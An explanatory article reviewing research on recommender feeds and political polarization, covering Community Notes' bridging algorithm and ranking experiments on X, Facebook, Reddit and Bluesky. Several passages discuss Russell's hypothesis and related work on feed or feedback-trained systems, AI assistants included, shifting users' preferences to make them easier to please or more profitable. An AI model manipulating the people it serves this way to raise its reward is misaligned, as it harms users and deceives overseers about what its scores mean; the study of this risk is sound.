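The Pinterest system also trains on simulated sessions in which the user's long-term profile stays fixed, so it cannot learn that a month of videos changes someone's political views. It can learn only short-term effects, such as one video making people want another like it.

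Other recent systems have longer horizons:

- *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that Pinterest trained recommendations partly on whether users came back to saved posts within as long as seven days. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on such return visits rose by about 1%.
- *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for later engagement in Pinterest's home feed, which the company tested for three to four weeks.
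- *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the long-run relationship between users and authors on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. On the short-video feed, it raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes another system, which maximises reward over a session, but its reported gains are estimated from recorded data.

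So Russell's first premise is becoming more accurate, though it described few large recommenders when he wrote. Kuaishou's small gains give no sign that its system had learned a powerful way to change its users, although a two-month test could miss a slow effect. A/B tests lasting weeks also give one-step rankers a longer horizon. Twitter's internal tests, for example, had shown that its ranked feed kept people on the site for longer. A feed that made users more engaged by changing their views would do better in such tests, if the effect was large enough to stand out from the other differences between the versions.

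### Whether extreme users are easier to predict

Russell offers no data for this premise. He reasons that partisans reliably click certain items, and that it is hard to imagine articles that committed centrists would click as reliably.

A predictable user also isn't necessarily valuable to the system, since someone who ignores 99% of posts is very predictable but earns the platform almost nothing. A system that maximises clicks gains from users for whom it can find many posts they will probably click, and some evidence suggests that partisans are such users. In the ranking experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, people with strongly left or right views were more likely than others to like or share the articles they opened. But those people already held strong views, so this doesn't show that a moderate who became more extreme would start to like or share articles as often.

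Even if partisans are profitable, football fans and keen gardeners may be too. A system that steers people towards profitable tastes would favour whichever are easiest to instil, and Russell's argument does not imply that these would be political. Politics made up only a small part of the median American Facebook user's feed in 2020.

### Evidence from real feeds

zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, put the question to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that existing ones did. Any gain from making people more predictable, zdgroff argued, would be tiny beside the gain from showing them what they already like. A commenter, reallyeli, offered the simpler explanation that people click extreme content, so systems that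 maximise clicks show it to them. Nobody in the discussion produced field evidence that favoured Russell's explanation.

The 2023 and 2024 experiments on X support only one of his premises, that posts can change the people who see them. Neither tested whether the changed users became more profitable, or whether X's system selected posts because they would have that effect. Engagement ranking can explain these results without any planning, because it already selects hostile posts for the immediate replies and clicks they get.

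The effects found so far are also much weaker than a 10% chance of conversion per post, but the mechanism could still work because people see so many posts. If each extreme post had a 0.1% chance of permanently converting a moderate, showing one would increase total clicks after 334 more posts, which an active user might see within a few days. Learning this from data would be harder, since each extreme post would raise the expected clicks on a later post by only 0.0003. A platform with hundreds of millions of users might have enough data to detect such a difference, but only if it trained its system on records covering the same people for long enough.

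reallyeli suggested a more direct test: offer the algorithm a choice between a post that people are likely to click and one that they are less likely to click but that polarizes those who do. A company could also apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. It would train two copies of a planning system on simulated users, one with users whose tastes respond to recommendations and one with users whose tastes stay fixed, then compare what they recommend. If the first copy more often chose polarizing posts with lower predicted clicks, that would be good evidence for Russell's mechanism. Outsiders can't run this test without the company's models and data.

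### Which changes are illegitimate

Even a company that could measure these shifts would have to decide which ones to prevent. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and a feed can supply those reasons. zdgroff distinguished changing what people want from giving them information, such as telling them about a channel they then choose to watch. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, replied that the line between the two is thin, and asked which side a change of mind about abortion would fall on.

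The baselines used by Carroll and colleagues avoid the need to judge each change, but they have other problems. A system that holds people to their original tastes would count all learning as harm. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently but keeps getting recommendations based on an outdated profile. Random recommendations allow tastes to develop, but nobody would choose such a feed, and there is no particular reason to regard the views people would form under it as their own.

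Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the system's incentive to change people without giving it an incentive to keep them the same. This approach would leave room for changes that come from good arguments or evidence. It would also apply beyond feeds, because any system trained on human feedback, including an AI assistant, could score better by making people easier to please. But a system without the incentive can still change people by accident, as the one-step recommender did in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues.

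*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which people who know that a feed influences them can limit unwanted changes in their opinions by consuming less of what it recommends, while still getting some value from it. Consuming less protects only people who notice the influence, and a gradual change of opinion is easy to miss.

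*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences from a baseline, and acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. Such limits would restrict a feed that made people less hostile to their opponents as tightly as one that made them more hostile, so anyone who builds a feed to reduce polarization must also defend the direction of the change.

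## Objectives designed to reduce polarization

A feed meant to reduce polarization still has to score every post. Researchers have proposed scores based on the variety of viewpoints in a feed, what users ask for, what a post contains and who approves of it. Platforms could also limit the influence of very active accounts. These objectives would not all rank the councillor's post (A) and the partisan attack (B) in the same order.

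### More varied viewpoints

An objective of exposure diversity favours posts from viewpoints that a user seldom sees. If a share p of a user's partisan posts comes from their own side and the rest from the other side, a simple measure is:

variety = 2p(1 − p)

This measure is 0 when everything in the feed comes from one side and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even split. Because it describes the whole feed, whether post A or post B scores better depends on what else the user has seen. It does not take hostility into account.

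The 2020 Facebook experiment on like-minded sources came close to maximising this measure. The average shares for sources with a clear leaning imply that variety rose from about 0.40 to 0.49, but polarization did not detectably change.

Exposure to opponents' messages can also increase polarization. In an experiment published in 2018, the sociologist Chris Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, while the change among Democrats was too small to distinguish from chance. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) cites Bail's research as a reason to doubt that showing people a variety of views is enough to improve relations between groups.

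The later Facebook result suggests that exposure to the other side does not usually backfire, but the two experiments added different content to people's feeds. The account in Bail's experiment reposted political messages, whereas Facebook users saw more posts of every kind from sources on the other side, and most of those posts were probably not political.

A more selective version shows people opponents who don't fit the stereotype. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. One replaced political posts with posts in which liberal figures took typically conservative positions, or the reverse.

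### What users ask for

A recommender that ranks by stated preference scores each post by predicting how the user would answer a question such as "Do you want to see posts like this?" A platform can survey a few users and train a model on their answers to predict everyone else's.

Suppose the model predicts that, in the party behind post B, 80% of people would approve of that attack and 50% would approve of post A, the councillor's post. In the party that post B attacks, it predicts 5% approval for post B and 40% for post A. If each user's wishes match their party's average, post B ranks first for its own side and post A ranks first for the other. The feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from users' answers also kept attacks on the reader's opponents.

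Surveys can also ask about polarization directly. Ovadya and Thorburn describe a proposal by Jonathan Stray to put feeling thermometer questions into the feed and link the answers to the posts a user has just seen. A platform could then favour posts that tend to precede warmer ratings. But a system trained this way would score better by changing its users' views. Russell warned about this incentive, although here the change would be towards less hostility. A warmer rating may also be the wrong target. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence.

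### Limits on very active accounts

A platform can keep its objective but change how much each person contributes to it. Suppose 100 committed partisans each react to 40 posts a day and 900 other users each react to two. The partisans make up a tenth of the users but supply 4,000 of the 5,800 reactions, or 69%. If the platform counts at most five reactions per person per day, their share falls to 22%.

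A cap on reactions matters most where people with more extreme views are also more active, as they were in the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues. It would reduce their influence without anyone having to label them as extreme.

Platforms can also limit the reach of individual accounts. X already lowers the score of a second or third post by the same author, which stops one account from filling a feed, but the first post keeps its full score even if it is an attack. Demoting accounts for extreme views would be more direct, but the platform would have to decide which views are extreme. Neither limit distinguishes a propagandist from a local reporter who posts all day during a flood.

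### Scoring what a post contains

Software can also judge the text itself. Google's Jigsaw unit built Perspective, a service that rates comments for toxicity, and later added "bridging attributes" such as curiosity, compassion, reasoning and the telling of personal stories. One ranking tested by Stray and colleagues ordered posts by the average of these attributes. Another also subtracted the average of hostile ones, such as insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage:

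score = average of bridging attributes − average of hostile attributes

The attributes were still experimental when Stray and colleagues used them between September 2024 and February 2025. A feed that uses them depends on Google continuing to run the service.

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, describe a general method for making such scores. They start with a concept that social scientists already measure with surveys, and turn the survey questions into instructions for people who rate posts. Once the raters agree with one another, the researchers rewrite the instructions as prompts for a language model, which can rate far more posts than people can. They call the result a "societal objective function".

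GPT-4 scored each post on the eight anti-democratic attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues later used on X. The sum of these scores was the post's overall score, so a feed could move high-scoring posts down. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, which is good enough to sort most posts but leaves many individual mistakes.

The method also works for other values. *Alexandria* (2025) presents a library of 78 values that a language model can score, and users set the weights. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* did the same with a set of basic human values. But if users choose the weights, the feed reduces hostility only for those who want it to.

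*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out that content scoring requires no information about users. It can therefore rate a post before anyone has reacted to it. Its main weakness is that it rewards the way people express themselves, so a polite lie can score higher on reasoning and compassion than a very angry but accurate account of police violence. It may also need new testing in each language, whereas counting who approved of a post works in any language.

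### Bridging and its mathematics

Ovadya and Thorburn define bridging as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides", and stress that the goal is better conflict, not the absence of conflict. No program can measure understanding directly, so most bridging systems use diverse approval as a substitute, favouring items approved by people who usually disagree with one another.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) writes a(s, G) for the share of group G that agrees with statement s. With two groups, there are several ways to combine the shares:

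- average = [a(s, G₁) + a(s, G₂)] / 2
- product = a(s, G₁) × a(s, G₂)
- minimum = the smaller of a(s, G₁) and a(s, G₂)

| | Approval in the party behind post B | Approval in the party it attacks | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (councillor) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Post B (attack) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The average gives the two posts almost the same score. If 60% of the platform's users belonged to the party behind the attack, overall approval would be higher for the attack (post B, 0.50) than for post A (0.46). The product and the minimum weight the parties equally whatever their size, and both rank post A clearly higher.

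The product and the minimum can rank posts differently. A post with approval of 0.9 in one party and 0.3 in the other has a product of 0.27, so it ranks above a post with 0.5 in both, which has a product of 0.25. The minimum ranks the evenly supported post first, 0.5 to 0.3. The product lets high approval in one group make up for somewhat lower approval in another, while the minimum depends only on the least satisfied group.

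A platform would probably add bridging to its existing formula instead of replacing it. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, post A scored about 0.12 for engagement and post B scored 0.42. If the platform adds each post's minimum approval multiplied by a weight w, post A ranks first only when w is above about 0.86. With a smaller weight, post B, the attack, would still rank first, even though the company could truthfully say that its feed uses bridging.

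The system also has to identify who usually disagrees. Polis, a tool for public consultations, infers this from votes. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's comments, and the software places people who vote alike close together on a map, then divides them into two to five groups. Stray and colleagues avoided collecting votes by having a language model predict whether a post would interest both an average Republican and an average Democrat. This method is much easier to run, but it relies on the model's predictions about the two parties instead of measuring their actual approval.

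### How Community Notes works

The largest working example of bridging is Community Notes, a feature of X that other companies have since adopted. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if the ratings suggest it appeals to people with different viewpoints. The algorithm selects notes but does not rank the feed.

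Twitter began testing the feature in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that a large or well-organised side could satisfy alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

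The constant reflects how generous raters are overall, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. Each viewpoint is a position on a line with zero in the middle. The product of the rater's and the note's positions raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note term is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

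The program has no data on anyone's politics. It adjusts all the numbers together to bring its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings, and people who rate alike end up near each other on the line. A penalty discourages large numbers. It is 0.15 times the square of the constant and of each rater and note term, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Because the penalty on viewpoints is one-fifth as large, the program favors explaining a rating by viewpoint over explaining it by helpfulness.

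Suppose someone writes a note correcting a claim in post B. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the constant be 0.2, the rater terms 0, and all raters' viewpoints either +1 or −1. With many ratings, the model gives roughly these results:

| Average rating at +1 | Average rating at −1 | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Does X show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 | +0.40 | No |
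| 0.9 | No ratings | 0.12 | +0.58 | No |

In the last row, the ratings are 0.7 above the constant. Helpfulness and viewpoint could explain this equally well, because nobody on the other side has rated the note. Since the penalties are unequal, the total penalty is lowest when the model assigns five sixths of the 0.7 to viewpoint. Even strong support from one side therefore adds little to the note's helpfulness estimate until raters on the other side also support it.

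The full procedure described by Wojcik and colleagues runs the model twice:

1. Leave out raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.
2. Fit the model. Provisionally label a note "helpful" if its note term is at least 0.40 and "not helpful" if it is −0.08 or lower. All others "need more ratings".
3. Leave out raters whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time, and people whose own notes did badly.
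4. Fit the model again and assign the final labels.

In the pilot, the third step removed about half of the raters and ratings. It guards against careless or malicious raters, but it also removes people who, for good reasons, often disagree with the eventual consensus.

#### Current rules

The thresholds are still 0.40 and −0.08, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). X has also added other conditions. A note's viewpoint must now be less than 0.5 from zero, and its "helpful" ratings must outnumber its "not helpful" ones by a minimum margin (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). X recalculates the model every hour and locks a note's status two weeks after the note is created. Since July 2025 it has also accepted notes written by AI systems, and human volunteers rate these notes in the same way. X now has further models for particular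 topics and groups of users, and one introduced in late 2025 allows notes to be published with fewer ratings.

Few ratings are a serious obstacle because of the penalty on the note term. Laprevotte calculates that it works as if every note began with about nine extra ratings that add nothing to its score:

note term = average unexplained helpfulness × k / (k + 9), where k is the number of ratings

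A note with an average of 0.7 needs 12 ratings to reach the threshold of 0.40, and a note with an average of 0.5 needs 36. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that fell short of the threshold but met the main model's other conditions. A third of them would have passed with enough additional ratings like those they already had. Many will never get enough because raters stop rating them. Among the older notes in this group, 69% received no more ratings from established raters after the third day.

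The formula can also penalize a note for a favourable rating. If the rating is less than 0.40 above the model's prediction for that rater, it lowers the average and can push the note back below the threshold. Laprevotte proposes a rule that avoids this. It would count raters on each side separately and publish a note if its support is at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as that of several notes X has already published.

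### True claims that one side rejects

Bridging measures approval, which is sometimes a poor guide, as four more invented posts show. For comparison, post A has a product of 0.20 and a minimum of 0.40.

| Post | Approval in the party behind post B | Approval in the party it attacks | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True report of a scandal in the party that post B attacks | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
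| Minority group's complaint about police searches | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Joke at that minority's expense | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Cat video | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The true report scores only slightly higher than post B. The formula doesn't take accuracy into account, so it gives a fact that embarrasses one party about the same score as an insult to that party.

This happens in Community Notes. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) analysed 1.9 million notes. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X published 6.9% of election-related notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period. The gap also appeared around elections in Britain, France and Germany. X published 39% of notes about scams and impersonation. The Institute for Democracy and Civil Society (2025) also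 found that polarizing posts in German were unlikely to get a published note.

Some unpublished election notes may have been wrong or poorly written, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to accurate notes being withheld. But the rule would produce such a gap even if all the notes were accurate. The think tank ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* concludes that the features that make notes credible across the political spectrum also limit their use on polarizing subjects.

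*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) makes the best case for requiring approval from both sides, even though this can reject accurate notes. A correction changes minds only if the people who believe the false claim take it seriously, and approval from both sides is a sign that they might. The platform also doesn't have to rule on what is true. This argument is stronger for notes than for feeds, because when Community Notes rejects an accurate note, the false post stays up uncorrected, as it would have without the system, whereas a feed that ranks posts by the same rule hides accurate reports that people would otherwise have seen.

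### Minorities, shared prejudices and cat videos

An objective that rewards posts for appealing to both left and right can score a joke about a minority above a complaint from that minority, because most people in both parties belong to the majority. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that people on the left and right may share a prejudice, and that a post expressing it would bridge the political divide.

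Treating the minority as a third group protects it from attack but doesn't help it to be heard. If only 2% of its members approve of the joke, the joke's minimum falls from 0.60 to 0.02. But the complaint's minimum stays at 0.30 even if every member of the minority approves, because adding a group can lower a minimum but can't raise it. Each added group also gains a veto, so someone has to decide which groups deserve one.

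The cat video scores higher than everything else in the table. A feed ranked purely by diverse approval could fill with posts about pets and recipes, which would reduce hostility mainly by removing politics. Ovadya and Thorburn list this as an open problem, along with the possibility that people would learn to write "bridging-bait". One partial solution is to compare political posts only with one another, as Stray and colleagues did in their diverse approval ranking, which replaced posts on political or social issues with other posts on such issues. Even among political posts, though, the ranking may still place a tribute to firefighters above an argument about their pay.

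### Coordinated raters

Any rule that requires approval from both sides makes blocking easier than promoting, because a group can block a note by lowering its ratings on only one side.

If the correction with average ratings of 0.9 from both sides has 20 ratings, ten from each, its note term is 0.7 × 20/29 = 0.48, so X shows it. If six more people, three from each side, then mark it "not helpful", the note term falls to about 0.37 and the note no longer qualifies.

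*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the Community Notes algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. In some of them, a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted with little effect on other helpful notes. The simulated raters were more single-minded than real ones are likely to be, and the amount of suppression depended on how polarized the other raters were.

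People have tried to manipulate the ratings of community notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which had posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. A note refuting the claim reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note lost its status after about a day. Other raters might have brought it down anyway, but the article reports at least 20 more similar appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel.

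More patient manipulators could build up a rating history on one side, then use it to fake agreement with the other. The filter for unreliable raters would not easily catch them, because it checks whether people agree with the outcome, which a successful group helps determine.

### Countries without two clear camps

Community Notes places everyone on a single dimension. Wojcik and colleagues chose one dimension because adding a second improved predictions only slightly in the small pilot, but they expected to add more as the data grew. X's models still use one dimension each.

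Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared this line with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries, including Japan, Brazil and Poland, and found that it matched the main political divide in every one. So the method does not depend on American parties, but it can miss other important divides.

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted X's Community Notes model with two dimensions on 213 million ratings. The first dimension separates left from right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press, and adding it improved predictions of ratings that the model had not seen. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division between raters who trust institutions and those who don't, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

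A note can therefore fail despite agreement between left and right, because people disagree along a dimension that X's model does not represent. Adding this second dimension would not necessarily make the note pass, since the note term was equally low in both versions of the model. X would also have to decide whether agreement across one divide is enough when a note splits people along another, a choice Andreou and Sirivianos leave open.

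The model can do more harm where the divide it doesn't capture leads to violence. In its advisory opinion *Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, urges "extreme caution" in countries where politics, ethnicity, religion, language and caste intersect. In those countries, majority groups on both sides of the political divide could agree on a note that is false or dangerous for a minority.

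Small language communities have a simpler problem, a shortage of raters. X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of notes worldwide. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings each note received, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%. Of the languages they studied, only Hindi stayed below the worldwide rate after this adjustment. For most of these communities, recruiting more raters would probably help more than improving the formula.

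## What happened when such objectives were tested

The largest test of these objectives on real feeds is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking methods and tested three of the entries and two methods of their own. The team's two methods used classifiers from Google Jigsaw, which helped pay to test them.

Like Piccardi and colleagues, they altered people's feeds with a browser extension, but on Facebook and Reddit as well as X. The experiment included 9,386 American adults and ran from September 2024 to February 2025, before and after the presidential election. About 2,700 people kept the platforms' own ranking. The rest got one of the five new rankings on all three platforms, with 1,300 to 1,450 people per ranking. The extension delayed the comparison group's posts by the same amount, so slower pages can't explain differences between the groups.

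### The five rankings

Two of the rankings only reordered what the platform had sent. The first, Uprank Bridging, sorted posts and comments by the average of six of Jigsaw's bridging attributes. On average, posts moved by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. The second, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", also subtracted the scores for nine hostile attributes, giving the bridging and hostile groups equal weight.

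The other three rankings brought in posts from outside the user's feed. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts. Many replacements were posts that the language model GPT-4o had judged ideologically surprising, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. Others took a position the user would probably reject but came from a source the user would usually agree with, or took a position the user would probably accept but came from a source the user would usually disagree with.

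Diverse Approval replaced political posts with others predicted to appeal to both parties. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, predicted how an average Republican and an average Democrat would each rate a candidate post from 1 to 5. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the system favoured posts whose lower score was highest, which applies the minimum rule to predicted approval. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions.

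Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable, on topics similar to those the user had already seen. Left-leaning outlets got a quarter of the weight, moderate ones half and right-leaning ones a quarter. Add News removed nothing, and the inserted posts made up at most 15% of what a user saw in a day.

### Effects on polarization

Before the experiment began, the researchers registered a plan to average the effects of all the rankings. The table gives that average and the estimate for each ranking. Polarization and reported experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

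| Ranking | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
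| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The average reduction in polarization was 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 49th percentile. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.003 to 0.051, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

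The polarization index combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, compared with an average gap of about 40, and this change was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

About half of the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party and half from people feeling warmer towards the opposing party, though neither half is statistically significant by itself. The smaller gap is therefore only partly a sign of reconciliation. Participants also reported 1.7 points more trust in people generally, on a 100-point scale, which is consistent with some reconciliation.

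The rankings had no detectable effect on empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. Add News did not improve news knowledge either, although that was its main purpose. Support for political violence also stayed about the same. The estimate was slightly above zero, and its interval excludes a reduction of more than about 0.015 standard deviations. If the aim is to prevent violence, this result matters more than the thermometer result.

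"Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" each had a statistically significant effect by itself. The differences between the five rankings could easily be due to chance, though, so the results don't show that these two work and the other three don't. All five estimates point towards less polarization, which the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement cites as a sign that a variety of algorithms might work. This agreement would be stronger evidence if each ranking had its own comparison group. Because all five shared one, every ranking would appear to help if that group's members happened to become a little more polarized.

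Averaging across the five rankings gave the experiment more statistical power. The result suggests that feeds redesigned by informed researchers can reduce polarization on average, but it gives a platform little guidance on which design to adopt. The evidence is also modest, since the p-value is about 0.02 and a strict correction for ten main outcomes would require 0.005. However, four of the five rankings were designed specifically to reduce polarization, so the researchers did not pick this outcome afterwards.

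### Who stayed, and what they saw

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 qualified for the sample, mainly by keeping it for at least a week. The new rankings could have caused later losses but not these, because everyone had an unaltered feed for at least the first 14 days. Only 3,739 people, 40% of the sample, answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found that people with new rankings were no more likely to drop out than the comparison group, and that the same kinds of people stayed in both groups. Attrition therefore probably did not create the effect, but it made the estimate less precise and the sample less typical.

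Participants had also used the new feeds for less than the headline six months when they reported their attitudes. The researchers surveyed them in the week before the election and again in January, before the inauguration. The two reordering rankings began on 6 September, but the other three began in early October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook. Some participants had therefore seen an altered Facebook feed for only eight days when they took the first survey, and nobody had used a new ranking for more than about four and a half months by the second. The main estimate combines both surveys, with 5,700 respondents in the first and 3,739 in the second.

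About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The estimated reduction was 0.026 standard deviations among Democrats and 0.032 among everyone else, so the sample's political lean probably did not distort the average much. Participants may be unusual in other ways, since they used social media on a computer and accepted a tracking extension. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey that produced this sample.

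The extension worked only in the Chrome browser on computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. It recorded an average of less than nine minutes of use a day across the three platforms combined. Stray and colleagues reasonably expect a larger effect if a platform changed the feed on every device. However, the effect may not grow in proportion to the time spent, and people who mostly scroll on phones may respond differently.

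X might also matter more than the other platforms. Among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before the new rankings began, the reduction was 0.015 standard deviations and not statistically significant. But the confidence interval for this smaller group includes both zero and the main result, so this finding does not show that the rankings worked only through X.

### Less time on Facebook, more on X

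In the published averages, daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.2 minutes on Reddit (about 11%), but rose by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11%). Total time on the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes, or 11 seconds, a day. This drop of about 2% is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers don't know why X differs from the other two.

Stray and colleagues present these averages as covering all five rankings, but they may not, because they match the combined figures for the two reordering rankings to within about a thousandth of a minute. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives 0.29 fewer minutes on Facebook, 0.12 fewer on Reddit and 0.13 more on X. These changes are in the same directions as the reported averages, but the increase on X is less than half as large. Much of that difference comes from Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X by half a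 minute.

The rankings also made people's reported experience slightly worse. In the survey, people reported whether they had recently made a meaningful connection or learned something useful on each platform, and whether they had seen anything that affected them badly or that they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes produced most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be unpleasant to read and that the new posts displaced ones people valued, although Add News did not delete any posts. According to the announcement, the rankings never went through a proper cycle of user testing, so a platform might be able to fix some of these problems.

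Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic has the best overall record. It reduced polarization and raised social trust without a detectable decline in reported experience. It also needs no outside posts, so it would be one of the easier designs to install.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

For at least part of the feed, every ranking in that experiment started with posts the platforms had already selected. Bluesky lets outsiders build whole feeds for its users, so researchers led by William Brady could control the ranking from the start. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes their experiment, which *Nature* published in 2026. The researchers assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological,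 and one, called "diversified extremity", limited the influence of extreme users.

Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a separate post-election increase of 57.3% for political posts, so the 80% may apply to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological feed had the same share, engagement ranking raised it from about 25% to 39% after the election.

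This result agrees with the 2023 Twitter audit's finding that engagement ranking selects divisive posts. It is cleaner evidence in one respect, because Brady's team wrote the engagement formula and so know what it rewarded. The weakness is that their formula only imitates those the large platforms use.

The third feed showed users less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, but the two accounts of how it worked differ. Northwestern University says it demoted people who post a great deal, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive dialogue more likely to appear. Kellogg Insight reports that it did not moderate content and only reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies. Demoting toxic posts would obviously reduce toxicity, so the result is more interesting if the feed only limited accounts, because it would mean a platform can reduce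 toxicity without judging what anyone writes.

After the election, people with this feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This supports the idea that a feed can be less hostile and still enjoyable, although enjoyment is a different measure from time spent. People with the chronological feed also had a positive experience with less contentious content, so the reported advantages over engagement ranking may not hold over a chronological feed.

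Engagement ranking also made users think their network was more hostile to the other party, especially after the election, and misjudge how others felt about toxic posts. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, but Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that users thought others were less tolerant than they actually were. Kellogg Insight's version better fits Brady's explanation that users saw toxic posts followed by arguments and took the arguments as a sign of disapproval. It also fits the researchers' statement that the direction of the error surprised them.

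Despite this, the engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study interacted with toxic or moralized posts. The feed mainly affected how participants perceived their network. Bluesky's users also lean left, so many of them probably had few political opponents in their network to check that perception against.

### Three posts and a change of belief

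In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) studied ideological rather than affective polarization, along with the accuracy of people's beliefs. The numbers below come from the 2024 version, and the version published in 2026 reports the same main findings.

They first had 497 Americans vote on 72 short posts, which they had paraphrased from real ones. The posts argued for or against six claims. Three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. Three were forecasts that events would later settle, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Then 995 other people stated their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts about each claim and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the three posts in one of five ways:

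- at random
- by the most votes of any kind, up or down (plain engagement)
- by the most upvotes from people on the reader's own side (personalized engagement)
- by the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes (bridging)
- by the most upvotes from the other side plus "pass" votes from the reader's own side (intelligence-based ranking)

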